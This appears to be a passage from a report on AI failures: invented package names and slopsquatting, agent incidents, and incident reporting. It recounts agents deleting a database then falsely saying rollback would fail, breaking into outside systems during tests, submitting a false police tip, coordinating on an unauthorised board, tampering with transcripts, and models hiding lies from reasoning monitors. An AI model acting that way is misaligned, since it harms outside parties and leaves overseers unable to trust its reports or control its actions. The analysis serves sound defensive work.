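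A further weakness is that the same judges produce the forecast and check it afterwards. Suppose a model lies in 100 of every 100,000 replies and the judges detect half of the lies. The forecast and the measured live rate would both be 50 per 100,000, so the forecast would seem perfect.

This matters most for deception, because the judges often rely on the model's written reasoning. For example, they count a fact as fabricated when the model presents it as true but its reasoning indicates otherwise. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and better able to control what it wrote there. If a later model lied just as often but never revealed it in its reasoning, both the forecast and the measured live rate would fall, and OpenAI could mistakenly conclude that the model had become more honest.

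## Invented software packages in AI-written code

Invented software packages are easier to detect than lies because a program can check whether a package with a given name exists. Researchers have therefore measured this failure more thoroughly than most. But the damage and much of the evidence are outside the model developer's own systems, on the computers of people who install what a model suggests.

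### How a wrong name becomes a security hole

A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers add to their software, for example to read spreadsheets or draw charts. They get it from a registry, a public collection in which every package has a unique name. Python programmers mostly use PyPI, which lists about 857,000 names, and JavaScript programmers use npm, which lists about 4.2 million. Typing "pip install" and a name downloads and installs that package from PyPI. Anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and neither reviews a new user's first upload, according to Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026).

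A model writes a package name as it writes any other text, by picking likely tokens without checking the registry, so the package may not exist. One model apparently blended jscodeshift and react-codemod, two real JavaScript tools for rewriting old code, into "react-codeshift". In Python, a package's import name can differ from its name in the registry, so a model that has often seen the import name may wrongly put it in an install command. Requests with no good answer can also lead a model to invent packages. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas describes a colleague who asked how to connect a JavaScript project to an uncommon database and got the names of packages that nobody had written.

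Researchers call this a package hallucination. By itself it only wastes a few minutes of the programmer's time, because the install command fails with an error. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a name that models tend to invent and puts malicious code in the package. Suppose the shoe shop's engineer asks a coding assistant for a script that sorts returned shoes by supplier, and the script needs an invented package that an attacker registered last month. The install command works, and the attacker's code runs on her computer, where it can copy any passwords and access keys it finds. The attacker has never contacted her or the model's developer.

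*Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces the word "slopsquatting" to an April 2025 conversation about package registries' "404 logs", their records of requests for packages that don't exist. These logs show which missing names people are already trying to install, and therefore which names would be most valuable to an attacker.

### Two measurements, two years apart

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. An average of at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

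A name that a model invents only once is of little use to an attacker. To measure how often names recur, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented packages and ran each one ten more times. IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025) reports that 43% of the invented names appeared in all ten reruns. Different models rarely invented the same name, and 81% of the names appeared in only one model's output.

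Churilov repeated the study in April 2026 with five newer models and the same 39,969 prompts. About half of the prompts were questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. Each model answered every prompt once, which gave 199,840 answers after a few were lost. The figures below come from the fourth version of the paper, published in November 2026.

| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Answers with an invented package |
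|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini did worst on one measure and best on the other because it refused or gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package. The share of mentions is therefore the better guide to how much a programmer can trust a package name the model gives.

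The open model DeepSeek V3.2 invents package names at close to the rate of commercial models, so among leading models the large gap between open and commercial ones in 2024 has closed. Small open models still invent names far more often. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, asked eight of them to recommend packages in four programming languages, and on average 29.7% of the names were invented.

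### What counts as invented

Churilov's earlier figures were about a quarter higher. They came from comparing the models' answers with package lists compiled in 2025, so a package published after the list was compiled but before the test counted as invented. For the fourth version, Churilov looked up the names on the live registries, using two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as missing only if all four lookups found nothing. Churilov also compared each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer, so a name still counted as invented if someone registered it after the answer.

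Import names caused a larger error than the old lists did. Python code can correctly import "dateutil", but the PyPI package is called python-dateutil, so a simple lookup can count good code as a failure. Churilov removed 296 of the 1,394 mentions previously counted as invented for Claude Haiku 4.5, including 189 import names of real packages, 51 packages that already existed, and 44 names that no registry would accept.

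Djire and colleagues found another source of false alarms. Modules that come with Python, such as "math", aren't on PyPI, and counting them as invented raised the measured rates for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov also checked for this and found no such cases.

Even a correct count of invented packages depends heavily on the prompts. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) tested six models on 189 tasks that mostly call for well-known Python libraries, and found no invented packages in the resulting 1,134 programs. Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Churilov found an invented package in 5.11% of its Python answers. At that rate, about ten of its 189 programs should have contained one.

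Hillah and colleagues then used 100 prompts about obscure or made-up libraries, and 244 of the 600 programs (41%) contained an invented package. Some of the prompts included the false name, so this figure is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Together, the studies suggest that models are now reliable on popular libraries and that most of the risk comes from unusual requests. A developer who tests only common tasks could wrongly conclude that the problem has gone away.

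### Names that attackers could register

An invented package name is most useful to an attacker when many models produce it. Churilov found that all five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These were under 5% of the 2,282 different invented names in the study but made up 42% of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). Registries could therefore remove much of the exposure by blocking a short list of names, at least if ordinary requests resemble the study's prompts.

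Existing rules protect some names. Four of the 16 JavaScript names belong to a part of npm where only the Ember project can publish. PyPI also blocks some names, but its security team told Churilov that anyone could still register 41 of the names on an earlier version of the list.

Publishing a list of invented package names might help attackers, and Churilov tested this unintentionally. On April 29, 2026, Churilov sent such a list privately to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company, but accidentally put it in a public code repository the next day. It stayed public until November 7. By then, people had registered one of the 104 published names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 others (1.1%). Before checking any registry, Churilov had also planned a stricter comparison that matched names by length and by how often models produced them. In that comparison, people had registered none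 of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones.

Publishing the list had no detectable effect, but the experiment could reliably detect only a very large one, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. Perhaps few people saw the list, since its archived copy had only 20 downloads. A determined attacker wouldn't need it, because they could run the models to make their own list, which cost about $1,160 in Churilov's pipeline.

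One of the 25 newly registered packages contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Some of the registrations may have been defensive, because researchers also register names to keep attackers from using them.

The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI, and they kept suggesting them after the registries had removed the malware. This doesn't prove that attackers chose the names by studying models. Typosquatting, which relies on people mistyping the name of a popular package, is much older and can produce the same names.

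Durnas discusses a similar case, a malicious npm package called unused-imports. A model could easily shorten the name of the real tool, eslint-plugin-unused-imports, to this. The malicious package still had 233 downloads a week in early February. Durnas thinks slopsquatting is already happening but admits that nobody can prove what the attackers intended. This admission is notable because Durnas's company, Aikido, sells protection against such attacks.

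### Two harmless tests in the field

Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, noticed that models kept recommending a Python package that didn't exist, huggingface-cli. The AI company Hugging Face has a command-line tool of that name, but distributes it in a package called huggingface_hub. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes how Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the invented name, and another under a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automatic scanners. In three months, the first package had more than 30,000 downloads that he considered authentic.

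*Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower count, more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024, and points out that the cause is unclear. Some people may have followed a model's advice, while others may have read the command on a forum or guessed it from the tool's name. The installation instructions for GraphTranslator, an Alibaba research project, included the wrong command until someone corrected them. The AI Incident Database includes a news report of the case, although the package was harmless.

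The second name, react-codeshift, spread through agent skills, which are text files that tell a coding agent how to do a task. On October 17, 2025, someone added 47 AI-written skills to a public code repository, apparently without reviewing them. At least two told agents to run react-codeshift with npx, which downloads a package and runs it immediately. Other people copied the repository, and one of them translated one of these skills into Japanese. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen reports finding the name in 237 repositories and registering it himself on January 14, 2026, with an empty package.

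The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which Eriksen attributes to scanners and to services that copy the registry. It had 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 downloads over the next five days. Downloads of an unused package normally fall to zero after the first day, so he concludes that agents were following the skill. That is plausible, but 12 downloads are weak evidence, and the counts don't show who made them. None of the 237 repositories was a major project.

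The way the name spread is more worrying than the number of downloads. A model had to invent the name only once, and a newer model that never invents packages might still run the command because the skill includes it. Correcting the original file would leave the copies unchanged. Djire and colleagues tested a related situation by putting made-up package names into prompts, and the share of invented packages in the models' replies rose by as much as 45 percentage points.

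### Comparing the defences

The simplest defence is software that checks a registry for each package used in the finished code and warns the programmer about any that don't exist. Hillah and colleagues' version caught 88% of the programs with invented imports, and 96% of its warnings were correct. But the test also used registry lookups to decide which imports were invented, so it couldn't measure how well the method handles a name that an attacker has already registered.

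Retrieval gives the model information from the package registry before it answers. In Djire and colleagues' tests, this helped with Python, Ruby and Rust but made JavaScript recommendations worse for seven of the eight models. Self-refinement, in which the model reviews and rewrites its own answer, helped less on average.

Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing a package name that isn't on an approved list. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that detects an install command and then checks every possible next token against the list. Suppose the model has written "react-code" and the list contains react-codemod but nothing beginning with react-codeshift. The software sets the probability of "shift" to zero and leaves "mod" available. It lets the name end only when it matches a complete entry. This guarantees that every package in an install command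 is on the list, but the model can still choose the wrong one. The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities, so a company that rents a model may have to ask its supplier to implement the method.

Model editing changes a small number of weights. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called BOUND, which finds the parts of a model that most affect its preference for invented package names, then trains small additions to those parts on 50 prompts. The training makes real names more likely and invented ones less likely, and penalises other changes in the model's behaviour. The edited models improved greatly when recommending packages but only slightly when writing whole programs, where most users would want the improvement more.

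| Defence | Measured result | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Registry lookup | Caught 88% of programs with invented imports | Accepts any registered name |
| Retrieval | Invented names fell from 29.7% to 18.1% | JavaScript rate rose by 12.7 points |
| Self-refinement | Fell from 29.7% to 25.6% | Up to five extra rounds |
| PackMonitor | Fell to zero | Adds 0.05 to 0.3 seconds; covers only install commands |
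| BOUND, recommending packages | Fell from 44.2% to 15.3% | About two minutes of preparation per model |
| BOUND, writing programs | Fell from 26.2% to 22.8% | Lost up to 1.4 points on a coding test |

The researchers used different models and prompts, so the starting rates aren't comparable. A low rate can also result from overcorrection. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned all of Llama 3.1's weights on the same prompts, the model stopped inventing packages in install commands because it stopped naming packages at all.

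Unlearning, a newer proposal from Spracklen and other researchers, trains a model to stop producing invented package names, using the registry to identify them. Churilov describes the idea but gives no results for it. An attacker can get around it by registering an invented name before the training begins, because the name then counts as valid and the model isn't trained to stop producing it. Churilov's 1% registration rate suggests that this would affect few names, but attackers would probably choose the ones that models suggest most often.

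### Why checking that a package exists isn't enough

Registering an invented package name defeats the other defences in much the same way. A lookup of react-codeshift would have found nothing on January 13, 2026, but would have succeeded after Eriksen registered the name the next day. PackMonitor would also have allowed the name once it updated its list. If an attacker had registered the name first, both defences would have let the malware through.

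A lookup is therefore most reliable before an attacker registers the invented name, when the name is still harmless and the install command would fail anyway. The lookup can still help by keeping the name out of installation guides and skill files, where it might sit for months before an attacker registers it.

Hillah and colleagues tried to catch registered names by checking each package's public record. Their software treats a package as suspicious if, for example, it is new and lists no author. In ten programs, it flagged two real packages that had passed a plain lookup, and it estimated the probability of a problem at about 30%. Both may be legitimate new projects. These checks are a reasonable way to choose which packages a person should examine, but an attacker can add an author's name and wait for the package to age.

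A company can also restrict its agents to a list of packages that its staff have approved, and PackMonitor can use such a list. This would block newly registered malware by default, along with useful new packages until someone reviewed them. That inconvenience seems worth accepting for an agent that can install software without asking. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports that no coding agent ran any of the existing security tools before installing a Python package. Asking the user for permission adds little protection if, as Eriksen expects, most people simply press "y".

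### Why the best rate has barely moved

The lowest rate of invented packages was 3.59% in Spracklen and colleagues' study and 3.63% in Churilov's, although models became much better at programming between the two studies. Churilov suggests that developers may have gained nearly all they can from cleaning up package names in training data. Registries also change every day, so a model that answers from memory will always be somewhat out of date because its weights are fixed after training.

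The comparison may make the newer models look better than they are. Churilov's method of extracting names follows that of Spracklen and colleagues, whose figures probably also count some import names of real packages as inventions. If such names made up 14% of GPT-4 Turbo's apparent inventions, as they did for Claude Haiku 4.5 (189 of 1,394), GPT-4 Turbo's true rate was about 3.1%, lower than that of any of the five newer models. The newer models may also have seen the prompts in training, because the prompts have been public since January 2025.

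However, Churilov didn't test the strongest models. Two of the five were small, cheap versions, and GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning to save money. OpenAI has since released several more generations. The models also had to answer without tools, whereas a coding agent can search the registry before it suggests a package. Developers may have focused on those tools, so their products could have improved even if the models invent packages from memory as often as before. None of these studies measures how often the coding agents people use invent a package.

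### Whether the developer hears of the failure

Reports of invented packages often go to someone other than the company that trained the model. Churilov reported the shared names to PyPI and Socket, and found that npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports. The paper says only that Churilov plans to send each developer the results for its own model. Lanyado and Eriksen advise programmers, but neither describes reporting the failure to a model's developer. Eriksen traced react-codeshift to a specific change in a repository but doesn't say which model wrote it, so it isn't clear which developer should have received a report.

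The evidence is also split between the model's developer and the package registry. The developer can see the conversation in which the model suggested a package, but the install command usually fails later, in the user's terminal. The registry can record the failed request but not which model, if any, suggested the name. A user who gets an error will probably search for the right package without reporting the error to either one.

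Developers could find many of these failures without waiting for reports, because a computer can count them, as with OpenAI's goblins. They could extract package names from a sample of replies, look them up, and turn the most common inventions into regression tests for the next model. They would have to keep each name in the tests even after someone registered it, because otherwise the registered names, which are the most dangerous, would start to pass.

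## Agent incidents whose effects cannot be undone

A chatbot's wrong answer usually causes harm only after a person acts on it, but an agent can act on its own mistakes. For example, an invented package name does no damage until someone runs the install command, which a coding agent can do without asking. Agents can also delete records, send messages or alter another company's systems, and those changes remain after the developer rolls back the model.

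### Three separate repairs

Suppose the shoe shop lets its chatbot issue refunds, email customers and edit order records. A bad prompt leads it to refund 40 pairs of sale boots, email the buyers to confirm, and delete the day's orders. Restoring the old prompt takes a minute, but doing so doesn't recover the money or the deleted orders.

Restoring the affected system is a separate job, and it may be only partly possible. If the shop backs up its database at 3 a.m. and the chatbot deletes the orders at 3 p.m., the backup is missing 12 hours of sales. The shop may be able to rebuild those orders from its payment company's records, but it can't take back the emails.

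The shop must also limit what the chatbot may do, or the next bad prompt could cause the same damage. The right limit depends on how fully someone could undo the action.

| Action | How far someone can undo it | A suitable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Editing code, with earlier versions saved | Fully | Review before release |
| Deleting records | Back to the last backup | A database login that can't delete |
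| Paying a refund | Only if the customer returns the money | A clerk's approval |
| Sending an email or web form | Not at all, though a correction may help | A draft that a person sends |
| Publishing private data | Not at all once someone has copied it | No access to the data |

### Replit's deleted database

Replit lets people build software by instructing an AI agent. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin had spent nine days building a web app when the agent deleted the app's entire database of executive contacts, according to a report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* ("When AI deletes your database"). Lemkin had explicitly told the agent not to change the code. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) adds that the agent invented data that covered up the mistake.

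Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback wouldn't work. He repeated this publicly but soon corrected himself in a post that LatestLY reproduces: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Accounts differ on whether Lemkin or Replit restored the data, but all indicate that it was restored. The OECD's record, which has an AI-written summary, lists the loss as permanent, but Lemkin's own post is better evidence.

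The Stack, a technology news site, played the affair down as a social media storm and criticised Lemkin for believing the agent. That is a little harsh, because although the backups made the damage reversible, the agent's false statement could have persuaded a less persistent customer to give up on them. After an agent has caused damage, people should check the platform's own records to find out what they can recover, instead of asking the agent.

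Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". Over the following weekend the company began automatically separating development databases, which an agent can safely experiment on, from the production databases that live apps use. Masad also announced improvements to the rollback system and a mode that lets the agent discuss plans without changing code. NDTV quotes him promising a refund and a postmortem.

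The separation is the most important of these changes because it protects the data even when the agent ignores an instruction. It doesn't help when the agent's job is to change live data, as with the shoe shop's refunds, so the shop still needs backups and narrower permissions for that work.

### Tests connected to the real world

Several safety tests that came to light in 2026 also lacked a barrier between practice and live systems. Although these tests were not real use, they affected outsiders.

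In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Fortune (2026) reports that in one case, 15 real systems installed a software package from the test during the hour or so it was online. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude obtained and used. In another case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped when it concluded that the system wasn't part of the exercise.

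A model that mistakes a real company for part of a simulation, as in these cases, has less reason to leave it alone. Developers usually worry about the opposite problem, that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. The third model's decision to stop is encouraging, but it came after the break-in.

None of the affected organisations had detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them. Anthropic found the intrusions by searching about 141,000 transcripts of test runs. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a fourth case, from January 2026, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

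Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four cases and no others of similar severity. Finding all four is a good sign, but four cases are too few to estimate how many the search would miss.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately allowed internet access when it tested Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A failure that common is easy to find in 43 runs, and testers would normally be glad to find it before the public did, but each of the nine runs that revealed it was also an incident. AISI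 no longer allows internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases that the company considers much less severe. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and worked around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but outsiders can't easily check that judgement because the company withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request.

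One case became public in detail. On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site, the model submitted a tip about an unsolved killing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description of the killer.

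Anthropic's instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, the use of personal data and destructive submissions, but they didn't forbid sending an ordinary form. The engineers had evidently tried to list the dangerous actions, and such a list includes only the actions its authors think of. A rule that let the model read pages but blocked every submission would have covered this form without anyone having to anticipate it.

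The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic notified them on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. This fits Atherton and McGregor's idea of a near harm, because something outside the AI system prevented the harm. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) puts that delay at two months.

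A quicker report would have mattered much more if the tip had reached a detective. Rolling back Haiku 4.5 couldn't have withdrawn the tip, so the only useful repair was to tell the police it was false.

The usual ways of noticing failures can also miss a case like this, because ratings, bug reports and complaints come from users. The police weren't using Claude and had no reason to suspect that an AI had written to them. Only the developer had a record connecting the tip to its model, and it had to search for that record.

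Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company is changing its training to make this less likely. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* ("Anthropic cannot reliably control its AI agents"), adds that Anthropic considers its alignment training still insufficient for skills such as search and computer use.

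Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, also reports the suspension. The precaution is sensible, though testers will be limited to simulated websites in the meantime.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

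OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical but took part anyway, while a few refused.

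OpenAI's first explanation of the motive, given on July 21, was incomplete. It described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's database (OpenAI, 2026). Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Many already had a way to produce the right answers but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the company's version of the scorer made no such check. The break-in therefore did not improve the agents' scores.

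Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one ((0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47). Developers could reduce the pressure on agents by removing impossible tasks from their tests or by giving agents an acceptable way to report that they are stuck.

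The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data and credentials for its internal messaging platform. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset and used accounts on four other services. Later they gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or products.

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it, the equivalent of a rollback. This did not help Hugging Face, whose own staff had to contain the intrusion and work out what the agents had reached. Even after a company replaces stolen passwords, any data that has been published remains exposed.

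An earlier repair at OpenAI failed because it restored a system without adequately limiting the agents. On July 4 their activity caused an outage on an internal server that supplies software packages. Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board. In late May another team had seen an agent using the earlier board, but the managers handling the outage didn't know how significant that sighting was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings.

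Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19. OpenAI connected the two events only after contacting Hugging Face about credentials it had found in its investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI already monitored models' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. With hindsight, the engineers knew what to look for, so the monitor may do less well against unfamiliar misconduct.

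OpenAI asked the outside investigators to analyze only July 7 to 13 (Fortune, 2026), so the evidence for the earlier warnings and the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster comes from the company's own account. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it, and didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their own text notes it.

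The investigators' most troubling finding for anyone tracing an incident is that some agents experimented with making a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. They succeeded in parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined, though all the tampering the investigators saw was small in scale. A chatbot's log can usually be trusted as a record of what it wrote, but an agent with access to its own logging tools may be able to alter the evidence, so developers should keep a second record that the agent can't reach.

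OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. It is also isolating risky work more strictly and training models to stop safely when a task is broken. To avoid missing warnings again, it is setting clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

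### Limits on what an agent may do

Written instructions alone are a weak limit on what agents do. Replit's agent ignored an instruction, and Haiku's instructions didn't cover the form it submitted. At Hugging Face, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code but went ahead after taking another agent's "GO" on the message board as permission. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust such instructions. It would be safer if the software also checked that permission came from a person entitled to give it.

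Software can also stop an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A block must come before an agent deletes something because the deletion takes effect at once, whereas a chatbot user may still have time to question a bad answer that a filter missed.

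Human approval works best when the agent rarely asks for it. Suppose the shop's agent takes 1,000 actions a day, and a clerk needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take more than eight hours, and the clerk would probably start approving them without reading them. If only 20 of the actions are refunds or deletions, checking those would take ten minutes. The other 980 can go ahead unchecked, as long as someone can reverse them.

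People also have little time to decide whether to stop an agent. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good default because it favours stopping when the evidence is unclear. But at their average rate in July, the agents would have exchanged nearly 300 messages and files in that half hour. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. False alarms would then interrupt legitimate work, which seems acceptable in a test but less so when the agent runs a hospital's booking system.

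Tests of dangerous abilities need the strongest limits, because testers often remove a model's usual safeguards to find out what it can do. The July agents had run without the standard ChatGPT system prompt and harness. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, these could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise the infrastructure around it.

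## Sharing incidents between companies and with regulators

A repair protects only the systems that receive it. After the shoe shop fixes its prompt, a bag shop that rents the same model can still add the same harmful line. Larger companies have this problem too. After the Hugging Face break-in, Hugging Face and OpenAI each had only part of the evidence at first.

Companies learn from each other's incidents mostly through voluntary postmortems, press coverage and public databases. New laws also require companies to report some incidents to governments, but very little of that information reaches other developers.

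### What a useful report contains

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) work out what information an investigator needs from three kinds of possible cause. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training, system prompt and harness. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information available at the time. "Cognitive errors" are mistakes in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or carried out. The term doesn't imply that agents think as people do.

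Suppose the shop's agent wrongly refunds a pair of sale boots. The prompt may have left out the rule about sale items, the order database may not have shown that the boots were on sale, or the agent may have had both facts and overlooked one. The clerk sees the same wrong refund in each case, but the fix is different. An investigator can't tell which happened without a log of the prompt, the database's reply and any reasoning the agent wrote, although written reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its answer.

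Ezell and colleagues therefore want each incident report to give the exact version of the model and system, settings such as the random seed, the relevant log entries with private details removed, and the tools the agent could use. Developers should keep the complete logs and a record of recent changes in case investigators ask for them. Another developer reading the report would also want the cause, the fix and, above all, the regression test, which it could run on its own model the same day.

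Public accounts of incidents usually leave out details that other companies need to prevent similar failures. In 2025 researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the public advisories don't explain why Copilot complied. It may have treated the hidden text as the user's request, or identified it as suspicious and followed it anyway. To protect its own assistant, a competitor would need to know which of these happened.

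Companies also keep logs for a limited time, if at all. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to keep none. If a fault goes unnoticed for six weeks, the earliest logs of it may already have been deleted.

### Two public collections

Editors of the AI Incident Database work mainly from press reports, and anyone can submit a case. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the editors added between May and July 2026. Of these, 64 are in the groups for scams, political influence and sexual imagery, which consist mostly of deliberate misuse, and only 11 are in the group for agents and cybersecurity. By mid-November the newest entry was number 1,828, though the numbering isn't an exact count.

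That entry is about AI agents that tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, during safety tests by the firm Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI didn't name any model or developer in its report because it hadn't verified which were involved. This is fair to the developers, but a developer reading the report can't tell whether its model needs fixing.

The OECD uses software instead of editors to track AI incidents and hazards. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then pick out the incidents and hazards and write the summaries. The monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards on December 3, 2026, up from about 17,048 in mid-September, an average increase of roughly 33 a day.

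Many of these entries don't describe a failure. Of the nine dated December 2, six were hazards, and five of those were warnings, including one from Elon Musk about human extinction. The remaining three entries were two copyright disputes and a cyberattack. The monitor is useful for tracking public concern, but none of that day's entries would have given an engineer a fault to test for.

### Why more reports need not mean more failures

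Incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total, as Booth (2026) reports. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures that someone reports.

Suppose use of an AI system triples, its failure rate halves, and growing press interest doubles the share of failures that get reported. The number of reports triples (3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3), even though each use is half as likely to fail.

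The editors' choices also change the count. Fake videos around an election in Kosovo led Atherton to search older local coverage, and at least 15 of the 148 new incidents came from there. Another new entry was a wrongful arrest from 2021. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The OECD's software can also count one case more than once, because it may treat an article published more than four days after an event as a new event.

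The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This isn't good evidence of greater safety, because the share also falls when newspapers write more about other AI topics, such as company profits. Calculating a failure rate requires a count of uses, which developers have but incident databases lack. OpenAI could report violations per 100,000 replies because it had counts of both violations and replies.

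### Failures that happen again

The best test of whether companies learn from each other would be how often a published failure recurs elsewhere, but researchers haven't agreed on how to count this. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many. Classification can also obscure differences between incidents. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two crashes of the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and one after it misread a stop sign. A database could file both under the same harm and technical cause, even though they need different fixes.

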